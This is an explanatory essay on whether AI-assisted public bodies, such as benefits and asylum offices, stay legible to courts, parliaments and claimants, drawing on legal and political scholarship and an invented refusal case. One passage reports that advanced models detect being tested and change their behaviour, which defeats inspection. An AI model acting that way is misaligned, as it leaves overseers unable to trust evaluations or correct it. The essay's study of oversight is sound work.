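# Legibility of AI-assisted institutions to outside democratic oversight

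## What it means for an AI-assisted institution to be legible

An AI-assisted institution is a public body whose officials reach decisions with AI systems that draft, rank, summarise or recommend. Its legibility is how far outsiders can understand its decisions, attribute them to someone, and check them. Courts, legislatures and citizens are seldom present when an official decides, so they control public bodies largely by asking for reasons and records afterwards. This is harder when part of the work happened inside a model and part in the head of the person who read its output.

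### One refusal, three outsiders

Suppose a woman applies to a benefits office for a disability payment and sends in a form and two doctors' letters. An AI system summarizes her file on one page and recommends refusal. The summary leaves out the second letter, in which a specialist reports that her condition has worsened. A caseworker reads the summary, agrees with it and signs. She gets a refusal with his name on it and a paragraph of reasons that the system drafted.

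Similar offices already exist. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, describes a tool that summarises asylum interviews for the officials at the Home Office, the UK interior ministry, who decide the claims. The briefing is based on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses. Nobody tells the claimants about the tool. Illingworth points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that claimants may correct the record of their interview but may not see the summary. The ministry checked 203 of the summaries, and 45 failed. According to Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026), the British body that keeps the lists of people barred from working with children now puts an AI summary at the top of each referral, in about 1,200 cases a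 month.

If the refusal in the invented office came before a court, the judge would want the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons on which a court judges an agency's decision. The judge would test it for reasoned decision-making, the agency's legal duty to consider the relevant factors and give a satisfactory explanation. Suppose the record holds only the form, both letters and the signed refusal. A reader would assume that a person had weighed both letters. Only the machine's summary would show otherwise, and the agency may not have kept it. In the United States, *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports official guidance to that effect.

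A legislative committee would want to know how often the summaries omit evidence, how often caseworkers depart from the recommendation, whether refusals rose after the system came into use, and who approved the purchase. Its members could learn little of this from one woman's file. They first need to know that the system exists. They can find out from an algorithm register, a public list of the automated and AI systems that a government uses, if officials fill it in. The British register does not list the two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum casework.

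The claimant needs less information than either, but she needs it soon and in plain words. She should be told that a system summarised her file, that the summary left out the specialist's letter, and where and by when she can object. All of this has to be in her refusal letter, because she will see no other part of the process. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) treats such notices as the point where people meet the state's authority and can dispute it, and argues that the explanation in a notice must be legally valid as well as easy to interpret. If the letter doesn't cite the entitlement rule behind the refusal, she can't tell what to dispute, however clearly it is written.

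### Legibility and its neighbours

The word "legibility" entered political theory through James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which used it for how readable a society is to the people who govern it, the reverse of its use here. In 1085, for example, William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the word "accountability" to that exercise and observes that the relation has since reversed, with citizens now holding the authorities to account.

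*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reverses Scott's term in the same way. Caputo, a law professor who thinks AI could make government easier to oversee, calls the result "scrutability", meaning how readily the people who must oversee, contest or take part in administrative action can make sense of it. Decisional scrutability is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution that answers for it. A decision can have one without the other. The refusal letter looks good on responsibility, because it names a caseworker, but bad on reasons. A fully automated system that logged every step but named no official would have the opposite problem.

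Transparency is more modest. It makes hidden information visible and leaves whoever looks to understand and judge it. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), an analysis of the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft, distinguishes two meanings of the term. Under a logic of disclosure, the benefits office would release the summary, the instructions to the model and the error logs themselves. Under a logic of communication, it would describe them in its own words. The paper objects that debate about AI has shifted from disclosure to communication. Because neural networks are hard to read, scholars and legislators came to equate transparency with explaining a system's outputs. The party under scrutiny then chooses what to show, outsiders cannot check the explanation against what it explains, and keeping everything else secret starts to seem harmless.

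Most people cannot use raw documents, as Busuioc and her co-authors concede. They answer that lawyers, journalists and campaign groups can, and will raise the alarm for those who can't. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, expects more from explanations. He argues that the public need not be able to dissect every output, provided that an authority publishes stable principles for the system, sends short letters of reasons when much is at stake, and offers a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. The invented refusal favours disclosure on at least one point, because nobody reading a short letter of reasons would notice the missing medical evidence unless somebody could compare the letter with the summary and the summary with the file.

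Explainability is the degree to which a person can follow an account of a model's output. An account can be easy to follow without being true. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the output, rather than telling a plausible story afterwards. For example, "The medical evidence does not show a substantial limitation" is easy to follow, but a reader can't tell from it that half the medical evidence was left out.

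The claimant wants contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, focus on the information a person needs as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. They distinguish contestability from recourse, which is guidance on how to get a better result next time. According to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), someone seeking recourse takes the decision to be correct, while someone contesting it takes it to be wrong.

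The difference matters because the standard tool, the counterfactual explanation, suits recourse better. It describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, as in "you would have qualified if you could walk less than fifty metres". This helps someone plan a new application, but it doesn't reveal that the specialist had already reported such a limit and that the summary omitted it. More generally, Huang and Grote find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect decisions that went wrong because of errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

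Accountability asks the most. Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. It has three stages:

- Information: the actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, with explanations and justifications where things went wrong.
- Debate: the forum can question the actor, about the adequacy of the information as well as about the conduct.
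- Consequences: the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can run from a fine to a forced resignation to bad publicity.

Bovens requires that the actor could face consequences, because otherwise account-giving only supplies information. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself; an ombudsman with no power to punish can report to a parliament that has it. Transparency alone doesn't meet his definition, because publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone in particular to read it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses the three stages to grade AI governance arrangements. An arrangement is "failing" if any stage is absent and "strained" if, for example, the information depends on self-reporting. By that standard, a benefits office is failing if it publishes its own error rates but its head never has to answer questions about them.

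### Four sources of illegibility

Any of four obstacles may prevent an outsider from understanding the refusal, and a remedy for one may not remove the others.

Technical opacity, the obstacle peculiar to machine learning, means that outsiders cannot understand a decision process even when someone shows it to them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compares a model with a conventional database. An administrator can trace the logic step by step when a database query returns something odd, but when an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain and even to reproduce. A court could order the benefits office to hand over every number inside its model and still learn nothing about the missing letter.

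Secrecy means withholding information that outsiders could have understood. The Home Office refused to release the prompts for its asylum tools, the written instructions that steer the model, though any member of parliament could have understood them. It disclosed its data protection assessments only in redacted form. Abiri calls the two obstacles "complexity opacity" and "proprietary opacity" and considers them similar in effect, since both keep reasons from the public. Their remedies differ a good deal, though, because a court order or a statute can end secrecy quickly but cannot make a neural network intelligible.

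Responsibility can also diffuse between person and machine. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) formalizes this by representing a decision procedure as a tree, with a branch for each choice that each agent might make. If more than one agent is responsible at the end of some branch, the procedure admits diffusion, and with it a "circle of blame". The paper defines a "dictator" as an agent who can bring about any of the possible decisions no matter what the others do. The caseworker is a dictator by this definition because he can grant or refuse regardless of what the system recommends, so the diagram assigns the decision to him.

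The diagram doesn't show that he never saw the second letter. It also omits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, which can leave his formal power unused. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the result "authority confusion", in which human judgement and machine recommendation become so hard to separate that it is unclear who owns the final decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a bureaucracy must assign all responsibility to human beings, and that those people need real discretion as well as something to lose. Officials who can be punished but have no room to choose, perhaps including a caseworker with four minutes per file, form what the literature calls a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

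The remaining obstacle is volume and speed, which can defeat oversight even when every case is readable. Benefit decisions apply fairly definite criteria, so a court can usually tell whether an agency used the right standard, but as Caputo points out, appeals reach only a small fraction of so large a caseload. Internal checks can also cover very few cases. According to Open Rights Group, Home Office experts reviewed 0.3 percent of the asylum summaries generated between April and July 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff cuts, while an adviser at the border agency argued for keeping one. The Agriculture official was talking about AI tools in general, with tight limits on what they may touch, and not about entitlement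 to benefits, but the staff shortage he described would apply there as well.

The obstacles can also occur together. When Dutch families challenged an algorithm that helped tax officials assess childcare benefits, they learned that the officials could not access its inputs. Some officials reportedly justified decisions "because the algorithm said so".

### How widely governments use AI

The fullest official count of AI uses comes from the United States, where the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects an inventory from federal agencies. The 2025 edition, which OMB completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). High-impact uses carry minimum risk-management duties. At the Social Security Administration,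 17 uses, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing.

Government Executive reports that the number of listed AI uses rose 105 percent in a year, while Brookings reports 69 percent. The figures differ because they start from different counts for 2024. Part of the rise also comes from changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 chiefly by listing research projects it had previously left out. Where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60 percent of uses were still in pilot or at an earlier stage.

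The count is too low in other respects. It omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products in consolidated form instead of listing each use. Such products are widely used. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

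The invented benefits office could avoid the high-impact label. The label applies only if AI serves as the "principal basis" for a decision, and when AI makes a recommendation, an agency can almost always say that the principal basis was the official who signed. Brookings found that of 32 uses that lost their high-risk status between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, more than half lost it on this ground. The government's personnel office has advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category too, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

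According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), Britain's benefits department is testing a model that picks out claims for review under Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department gives the same assurance that staff will make all the decisions.

How much that assurance is worth is part of a larger dispute over whether institutions that decide in this way can escape democratic control while every signature, appeal form and committee hearing stays in place. It is also unclear whether law and design can make these institutions legible, given that the four obstacles call for different remedies. If they can, the remaining question is how much reliability would be lost, since a model simple enough to explain might make more mistakes, and officials who expect outsiders to read every word might make worse decisions.

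## The case that AI-assisted institutions can escape democratic control

People who think AI-assisted institutions can escape democratic control mostly expect officials to keep signing decisions, courts to keep hearing appeals and parliaments to keep questioning ministers, while all of them understand less and less of what they are dealing with. This would not take a machine takeover, or even a change in the law. Their case combines a philosophical argument about what gives a government the right to decide things for people with a prediction about what happens to an institution that comes to rely on systems it can't check. Someone could accept either part and reject the other.

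### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so constrain how people in the system deal with the data, with one another and with the public. Humans may supervise such a system and may make the final decisions. Markets constrain people through prices, bureaucracies through rules and algocracies through algorithms, but an algocracy can exist within an ordinary bureaucracy. By this definition the invented benefits office is already an algocracy, even though a caseworker decides every claim, because he sees only what the system put on the page.

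Danaher distinguishes two complaints about these systems. The first, "hiddenness", is that people's data is collected and used covertly, without their consent. The second, opacity, is that human reason cannot follow the basis on which the systems work. When he wrote, in the mid-2010s, hiddenness already had a large literature and a body of privacy law, while opacity had received much less attention. He considers opacity at least as serious because it bears on legitimacy, the property a coercive public procedure must have to exercise authority rightfully. A government could get everyone's consent to use their data, publish all the data it holds, and still decide their claims in a way that none of them could follow.

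His argument copies the form of one by the political philosopher David Estlund about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund's runs like this:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and the legitimacy of a procedure depends on whether it reaches the better ones.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest which outcomes those are.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when these people have sole or predominant authority.
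4. Therefore decisions are more likely to be legitimate when authority lies with an elite of knowers.

Estlund does not welcome this conclusion. He avoids it by denying that knowing best is enough. A procedure must also be justifiable to the people who live under it, through reasons that they can find out and understand, and experts may fail that test because they know more than they can put into words. Danaher puts algorithms in the experts' place. To do so he borrows a point from another philosopher, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, that the favoured group needn't be wiser in general. People might defer to it on one kind of decision, for a while, because it does better on that kind. This is also roughly how an agency comes to buy a fraud-detection model. The resulting argument is short:

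1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher argues that citizens need more than a rough understanding of a system, because respecting them as moral equals requires more than telling them that it gets good results. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind those results, though they needn't follow every detail. This answers anyone who objects to the opening premise on the grounds that taxpayers need only know that a system picks out likely evaders, not which factors it uses. He uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate the difference between knowing a system's purpose and understanding how it works. An algorithm there puts each item on whatever shelf has room, so unrelated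 products end up side by side. Everybody can see that this saves space and time, but no worker can find anything without a route plotted by the computer.

The other premise raises the question of why governments don't just build systems that people can follow. He sees three obstacles that reinforce one another. First, trade-secret law and officials' fear that people will game the system keep many algorithms secret. In national security, the agency is secret as well, which the law professor Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box". Second, machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their designers often can't tell why they produce a given output. Third, each new algorithm is built on top of older ones by other teams, so the output depends on how they all interact. If the programmers do understand the whole system, citizens are ruled by programmers instead of algorithms,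 which is the problem Estlund started with.

### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher uses "resistance" to mean blocking and dismantling algocratic systems. He doubts that it would work, because the technology is everywhere and increasingly hard to notice, but his main objection is moral, since a society that refused all such systems would lose something of real value. For example, tax agencies are short of staff, and an algorithm can find patterns of evasion that their employees would miss, which brings in money for public services. Some scholars also argue that automated decisions could treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases do. Danaher doesn't endorse this, since programmers can build their own biases into code, but he thinks careful design might reduce the problem. His position is harder to dismiss than a general dislike of computers because he expects governments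 to adopt opaque systems for good reasons.

"Accommodation" means keeping the systems while preserving some role for people. The obvious way is to require human review. European data protection law did this in 1995, when it gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. Danaher replies that a reviewer can do little with a system that nobody can interpret. Even if the law allowed only interpretable systems, specialists would have to interpret them, and citizens and judges would seldom have the confidence to contradict the specialists. *Beyond transparency*, a paper on how governments explain their algorithms, similarly concludes that transparency and counterfactual explanations are meant to empower individuals but also create relationships of dependence.

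Two of his other candidates are clearly inadequate. If everyone had drugs or implants that improve thinking, ordinary citizens might match the experts, but not a system that sorts billions of data points. "Sousveillance", in which citizens film and record the authorities, would collect more evidence but would not explain it.

The remaining candidate is to give every citizen an AI assistant. This idea was speculative in the mid-2010s, but a claimant today can paste her refusal letter into a chatbot. Danaher raises three difficulties. First, data analysis mainly benefits whoever controls the large datasets, and individuals don't control them. Second, most people would have to trust somebody else to build their assistant. Third, people with assistants might receive good advice without taking part in the decision-making. In chess, teams of humans and computers were then playing better than either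 alone, but the best teams were not those whose human members understood the game best, because strong players second-guessed the machine too often.

The invented refusal suggests that he is partly wrong about this. An assistant that had both doctors' letters could notice that the office's reasons take no account of one of them. But only the office has the summary, so the assistant could not tell the claimant whether the summary left the letter out or the caseworker read the letter and discounted it. The assistant would therefore help her to appeal but tell her little about how the office works. He concludes that a legal right to review, combined with some way of raising citizens' understanding, might be enough, but he is pessimistic about raising that understanding in time.

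### Reasons and expertise

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari give a fuller argument than Danaher does for why legitimacy requires comprehension. They begin from Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy, in which citizens have an interest in being treated as equals and in being able to see that they are. On this theory, agencies and courts get most of their authority from the elected legislature, so citizens need to be able to check that a particular decision carries out what the legislature decided. They can do this only if the decision rests on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and those reasons are accessible to the person affected and to other interested parties.

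Machine learning has trouble meeting either condition, the three argue. Police may fine a motorist because her car exceeded the limit, but not because she drives a sports car and people with sports cars tend to speed. A model that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending is closer to the second case, since it measures how much he resembles people who reoffended and got caught. Four obstacles limit access, and each makes the others worse: people can't interpret the model's internal numbers, researchers have only a limited theory of why such models work, officials and the public know even less, and a vendor may keep even the intelligible parts secret.

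This argument was about models that classify people, but a language model can draft a refusal that discusses the individual claimant and perhaps cites the right rule and form. The refusal then appears to give the kind of reason that a risk score lacks. It meets the condition only if it faithfully explains the decision, and fluent prose is no evidence that it does. Newer systems may therefore make the defect harder to notice without removing it.

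Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari conclude that if nobody used to explain a step in a decision, such as recognising a driver from the photograph on his licence, no explanation is required when a machine takes it over. They also argue that even opaque systems can be legitimate if the institution around them is public and gives reasons. Officials must justify in accessible terms why they introduced the system, and the bodies that hear citizens' appeals must not use it themselves. On their view, an institution that met these conditions would still be under democratic control, even if parts of its work were unintelligible.

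Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, base their criticism on American constitutional law. The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which passes much of it on to agencies. Lawyers and judges have long defended this odd arrangement as practical, because the world is complicated and agencies can build expertise, use discretion and respond quickly where a legislature can't. They argue that an agency that hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand discards the qualities that justified giving it power. In litigation over home care in Arkansas, for example, officials admitted that they did not know how their own system worked. Calo and Citron ask why Congress, if it liked automation, wouldn't hire the software companies itself.

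Calo and Citron also answer a defence of automation by Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, who see no constitutional obstacle to it. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a machine-learning system always has a goal that somebody set, so the goal could serve as the principle. Calo and Citron doubt that a quantity for a program to maximise resembles an instruction to officials who are supposed to use their judgement. More importantly, they think this defence confuses the legal test with the reasons for having it. A delegation could pass the test and still make no sense, because the agency no longer knows anything that Congress doesn't.

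Their evidence is narrower than their thesis. It comes largely from lawsuits against state agencies, while their constitutional argument concerns federal ones, and they acknowledge that the step between the two is speculative. Evidence from lawsuits also leaves out successes. They want agencies to keep using technology but to choose tools that add to the agencies' expertise. An AI-assisted institution might seem to do that, since it keeps its officials and gives them help, but it is unclear whether those officials would still be experts after ten years of that help.

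### How dependence could grow

The benefits office could come to depend on its AI system over a decade. At the start, its caseworkers have read thousands of complete files and can tell when a summary looks thin. The system works well, so the office takes on more claims with fewer people, and new caseworkers learn the job from summaries. Eventually the last person who could decide a claim from the raw file retires, and the office can no longer get through its caseload unaided. If a court then finds something wrong with the system, the minister can apologise and order improvements, but can't switch it off without stopping the payments.

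Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this pattern "failure by success". They describe it using principal-agent theory, which social scientists use to study what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that it can't fully monitor. Principals want competent agents, but an agent far more competent than its principal is difficult to monitor or overrule, and delegation becomes hard to reverse once the principal has lost its own skills. The gains are visible to everyone early on, while the loss of control comes later.

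Outsiders may likewise lose their ability to oversee institutions. A lawyer, auditor or journalist who wants to check ten thousand AI-assisted decisions will probably need AI to do it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) foresee a state in which human review of AI decisions depends on more AI, politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass and what existing law means, and oversight boards still meet but control little. In their account, this can happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone.

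The most original part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is their explanation of why citizens might fail to stop the process. They argue that elections are only one reason states pay attention to people, and perhaps not the main one. States also need people to pay taxes, serve in the army, staff the offices and obey the law without constant force, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue have less of this need, and they tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they can do without. If AI came to do most of the work and generate most of the revenue, every state could be in that position, and any government that held back from using AI this way would be at a disadvantage against rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this.

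The argument depends on a long series of conditions, above all that AI replaces human labour across most of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, says that such accounts assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people are gradually disempowered. Politics could interrupt the process at many points. Democracies also pay pensions and disability benefits to people whose labour they don't need, which suggests that votes and moral conviction have some influence of their own. A defender could answer that these people live in states that still depend on the labour of most of their citizens, and this disagreement is hard to settle by looking at present-day governments. The narrower claim that formal oversight can continue while its substance weakens doesn't require full automation of the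 economy.

How much oversight weakens depends partly on how capable the system is compared with its overseers. Oversight assumes that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* examines what happens as that assumption fails. The paper compares six governance arrangements, ordered roughly by the gap in capability. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is near the bottom. It predicts about as well as untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could assess it if the company that makes it disclosed how it works, so compulsory disclosure would solve most of the problem. The US medical device regulator has a harder task. It has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and although its staff could examine any one of them, the total number strains their capacity.

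The most advanced general-purpose models can detect with nearly 80 percent accuracy when someone is testing them, and they adjust their behaviour accordingly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that disclosure stops working for such models, because an inspector with full access to the model and its training logs may still be unable to predict reliably what it will do in ordinary use. Disclosure also fails when the party under scrutiny writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, as AI companies do under their voluntary safety commitments.

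The paper finds the most consistent strain on public justification and on people's ability to contest what happens to them, since both require someone to follow the system's reasoning. The power to correct a system or shut it down holds up better, because a regulator can order a machine off without knowing how it works. But that power is less reassuring when an institution depends on the system. The benefits office in the example has an off switch but relies on the system too much to use it.

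These findings are tentative, since one author made all the ratings and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The medical-device regime shows less strain than the sentencing tools, even though its technology is more advanced, apparently because the regulator has strong legal powers. The arrangements at the top also have the weakest institutions, so the comparison can't show whether capable systems or weak rules cause the trouble. None of the six cases is a benefits office, and the most similar, criminal sentencing, lies at the end where disclosure works. But a benefits office that summarises its files with a general-purpose language model uses technology much closer to the other end.

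The public could lose control of an institution without anyone wanting to hand power to machines, and a law against doing so might not prevent it. An office whose caseworkers sign whatever the AI system recommends could still comply with a rule that humans stay in control, unless the rule also specified what the caseworkers must be able to check.

### Trust without a sense of control

If people noticed that they were losing control, they might vote to get it back. Wuttke and colleagues tested how people in Britain react to AI in government with a survey experiment whose hypotheses and analysis they registered in advance. They recruited 1,201 people online, in proportions resembling the British population by age, sex and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on tax, welfare and bail. For each topic, chance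 determined which version they saw:

- human officials do the work, as now;
- AI does it, with benefits such as greater efficiency;
- AI does it with the same benefits, but the text adds a warning about dependency (the state loses its own capacity), contestability (people can't fully challenge decisions) or assessability (nobody can see how the system decides).

After each description, participants rated their trust in government and how strongly they felt that control over important decisions was slipping away. They also said whether the state should use more or less AI.

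The version with benefits and no warning raised trust from 3.21 to 3.71. It also increased the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale, an effect the researchers had not predicted either way. The warnings increased this feeling much more, from an average of 4.14 when humans did the work to 5.43 after the dependency warning, 5.36 after the contestability warning and 5.43 after the assessability warning. These increases of 0.84 to 0.89 standard deviations are large for a paragraph of text. After each warning, trust was lower than it was for human officials, and between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of participants wanted the state to use less AI.

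The larger effects are less informative. People who had just read that AI makes government unaccountable reported feeling that government was unaccountable. No version criticised human officials in the same way, so the results can't separate the reaction to AI from the reaction to bad news about the state. The experiment also measured how people felt, and they may feel in control when they aren't.

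The smaller result is more relevant to the case for escape. People told only about the benefits trusted the government more and felt less in control of it. People who feel this way have no particular reason to protest, so the office can keep expanding its use of AI until something goes badly wrong. But the warnings also worked on people who had read about the benefits, so efficiency doesn't seem to secure permanent consent, provided somebody discovers the problems and tells the public.

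### Is opacity itself the wrong?

In one reply to the philosophical part of the case, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues that Danaher oversimplifies the connection between opacity and illegitimacy. On this account, opacity makes government illegitimate only because it results in rulers violating the public's rights and their own obligations to the public. An algorithm, though, does not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense. Standards developed for human rulers therefore apply with less force to algorithmic ones, and anyone who considers rule by algorithm illegitimate needs a new argument.

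Volkov's reply is a serious problem for an objection to government by algorithms alone. It is a much weaker defense of the benefits office, where human officials still owe the claimant a fair hearing and reasons for their decision. If the system's opacity prevents them from giving her either, they violate her rights, which is what makes opacity matter on Volkov's view. The reply does require a critic to name the right that somebody lost because a model is hard to understand, rather than only point out that it is.

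Chomanski replies that Danaher's argument compares real machines with ideal people. He imagines a queen who judges cases and is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A sage begins to advise her without ever explaining the advice. Independent auditors find that the sage's advice makes the queen's verdicts more accurate, and that they would be more accurate still if she always deferred to the sage. Chomanski thinks defendants should welcome the sage. He adds that real judges resemble the queen. In research on bail, judges listed many considerations that they said guided them, but they mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters also know little about how their government makes decisions, since learning would take each of them more effort than one vote is worth. They may therefore lose little understanding if AI makes those decisions harder to follow.

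He grants that comprehension has some value. He observes that nobody would call a city's public consultation open to all if it were held somewhere reachable only by helicopter, and that a system people can understand only after expensive training is no better, especially when it mostly judges the poor. He suggests weakening Danaher's premise so that incomprehensibility counts against a decision's legitimacy by degrees and better outcomes can outweigh it.

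That seems right about the premise, which is too strong because it would condemn much government that never used a computer. The comparison with judges is less convincing. Courts and agencies have to give reasons and keep records because nobody can look inside an official's head, and an appeal court can compare a judge's stated reason with the evidence whatever the judge's private motives were.

In the example, Chomanski also assumes that trustworthy auditors can tell who is more accurate. In bail cases, they can count how many released defendants fail to return or commit new crimes. But no later event shows whether it was right to refuse a disability claim, so an auditor would have to read the whole file and judge it afresh. If the prediction about dependence is correct, fewer and fewer people will know how to do that.

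## The case that existing law can hold them to account

Chomanski compares AI with real judges instead of ideal ones, and several American legal scholars have built a more practical position on the same comparison. They think AI changes less than its critics say, because courts can still judge an agency that uses it by the agency's evidence and stated reasons. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, has defended this view with various co-authors since 2017. He also thinks critics exaggerate how new the practice is. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that he reminded a panel that contractors used to photocopy public comments on proposed rules, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. Language-processing software now does this job.

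### People as the benchmark

In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency should compare an AI tool with the people who do the work now. Those people get tired, forget things and look for evidence that supports what they already think. Working in groups can make this worse, because members keep quiet to preserve agreement or leave the effort to others. Their *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) describes human judgement as a set of algorithms too, arguably more complex than digital ones and far from transparent. A tired caseworker may refuse a claim he would otherwise have granted, and sincerely believe the medical evidence was the reason.

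Researchers can detect this in a large bureaucracy by comparing the results of many officials who decide similar cases, though nobody can observe it in a single case. Americans denied disability benefits by the Social Security Administration can appeal to its administrative law judges. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard the appeal. The estimate held constant various characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices. Social Security officials said the variation was unsurprising, given how complex appeals are and how much discretion judges have.

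The raw differences in asylum cases are larger still. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from TRAC, a research project that compiles US immigration court data, compares individual judges over six years. In San Francisco, one judge granted 97.1 percent of asylum claims and another granted 4.8 percent. In New York, judges' grant rates ranged from 2.6 percent to 92.4 percent.

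Some of the variation between judges comes from their caseloads rather than their personal leanings, since some hear more detained applicants or more people from particular countries. One judge denied just under 14 percent of claims in San Francisco and 94 percent after moving to Cleveland, according to TRAC. But large differences between judges remained when GAO applied statistical controls in 2008. It looked separately at people who had sought asylum on their own initiative, rather than as a defence against deportation. In 14 of 19 immigration courts, these applicants were at least four times more likely to succeed before the judge most inclined to grant asylum than before the judge least inclined.

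These figures are strong evidence that human decisions are inconsistent, and the written reasons for a refusal won't show that another judge would have allowed the claim. The figures are weaker evidence that a machine would decide better. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that denials rose to 94 percent after the government replaced much of the bench. Judges who deny that many claims will mostly agree with one another, but their agreement alone doesn't prove that their decisions are accurate.

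For some tasks, Coglianese and Lai can cite direct comparisons of people and algorithms, such as a bail study which estimated that an algorithm could reduce jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. There is no similar outcome to count when disability claims are refused. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, consider this line of argument far too optimistic where machines make decisions about people. They say the same of the claim that people and machines do better together.

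### What courts require

*Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of openness in American law. "Fishbowl transparency" lets the public see what information the government holds and what it is doing. "Reasoned transparency" requires the government to explain why. Both have limits; for example, freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets, and a statement of reasons can be short. The opacity of machine learning is mainly a problem for reasoned transparency.

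They answer that courts have never required a full account of how a decision was reached. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally looks only at the administrative record and may not probe the official's mental processes. It considers whether the agency took account of the relevant factors and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice, so it can uphold a well-justified decision even if the official began with a hunch. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that because courts don't need to see into administrators' minds, they should have little need to see inside a model. Courts make a narrow exception for bad faith, and in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected as "contrived" the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, as National Law Review's *Going Beyond* recounts.

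If an agency let an algorithm decide individual cases, they think it could satisfy due process by disclosing:

- what the model predicts, and its objective function, the mathematical statement of what it optimises;
- the data it used about the person, so that she can correct mistakes;
- how often the model is wrong on a set of test cases;
- the results of checks that the system ran properly.

They compare this with a food inspector's thermometer. An inspector who penalises a business for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate and that she used it properly, but she needn't explain how it works. American courts also weigh the person's interest against the risk of error and the cost to the government when they decide how much procedure is due. A tool that makes fewer mistakes for less money does well on the last two factors.

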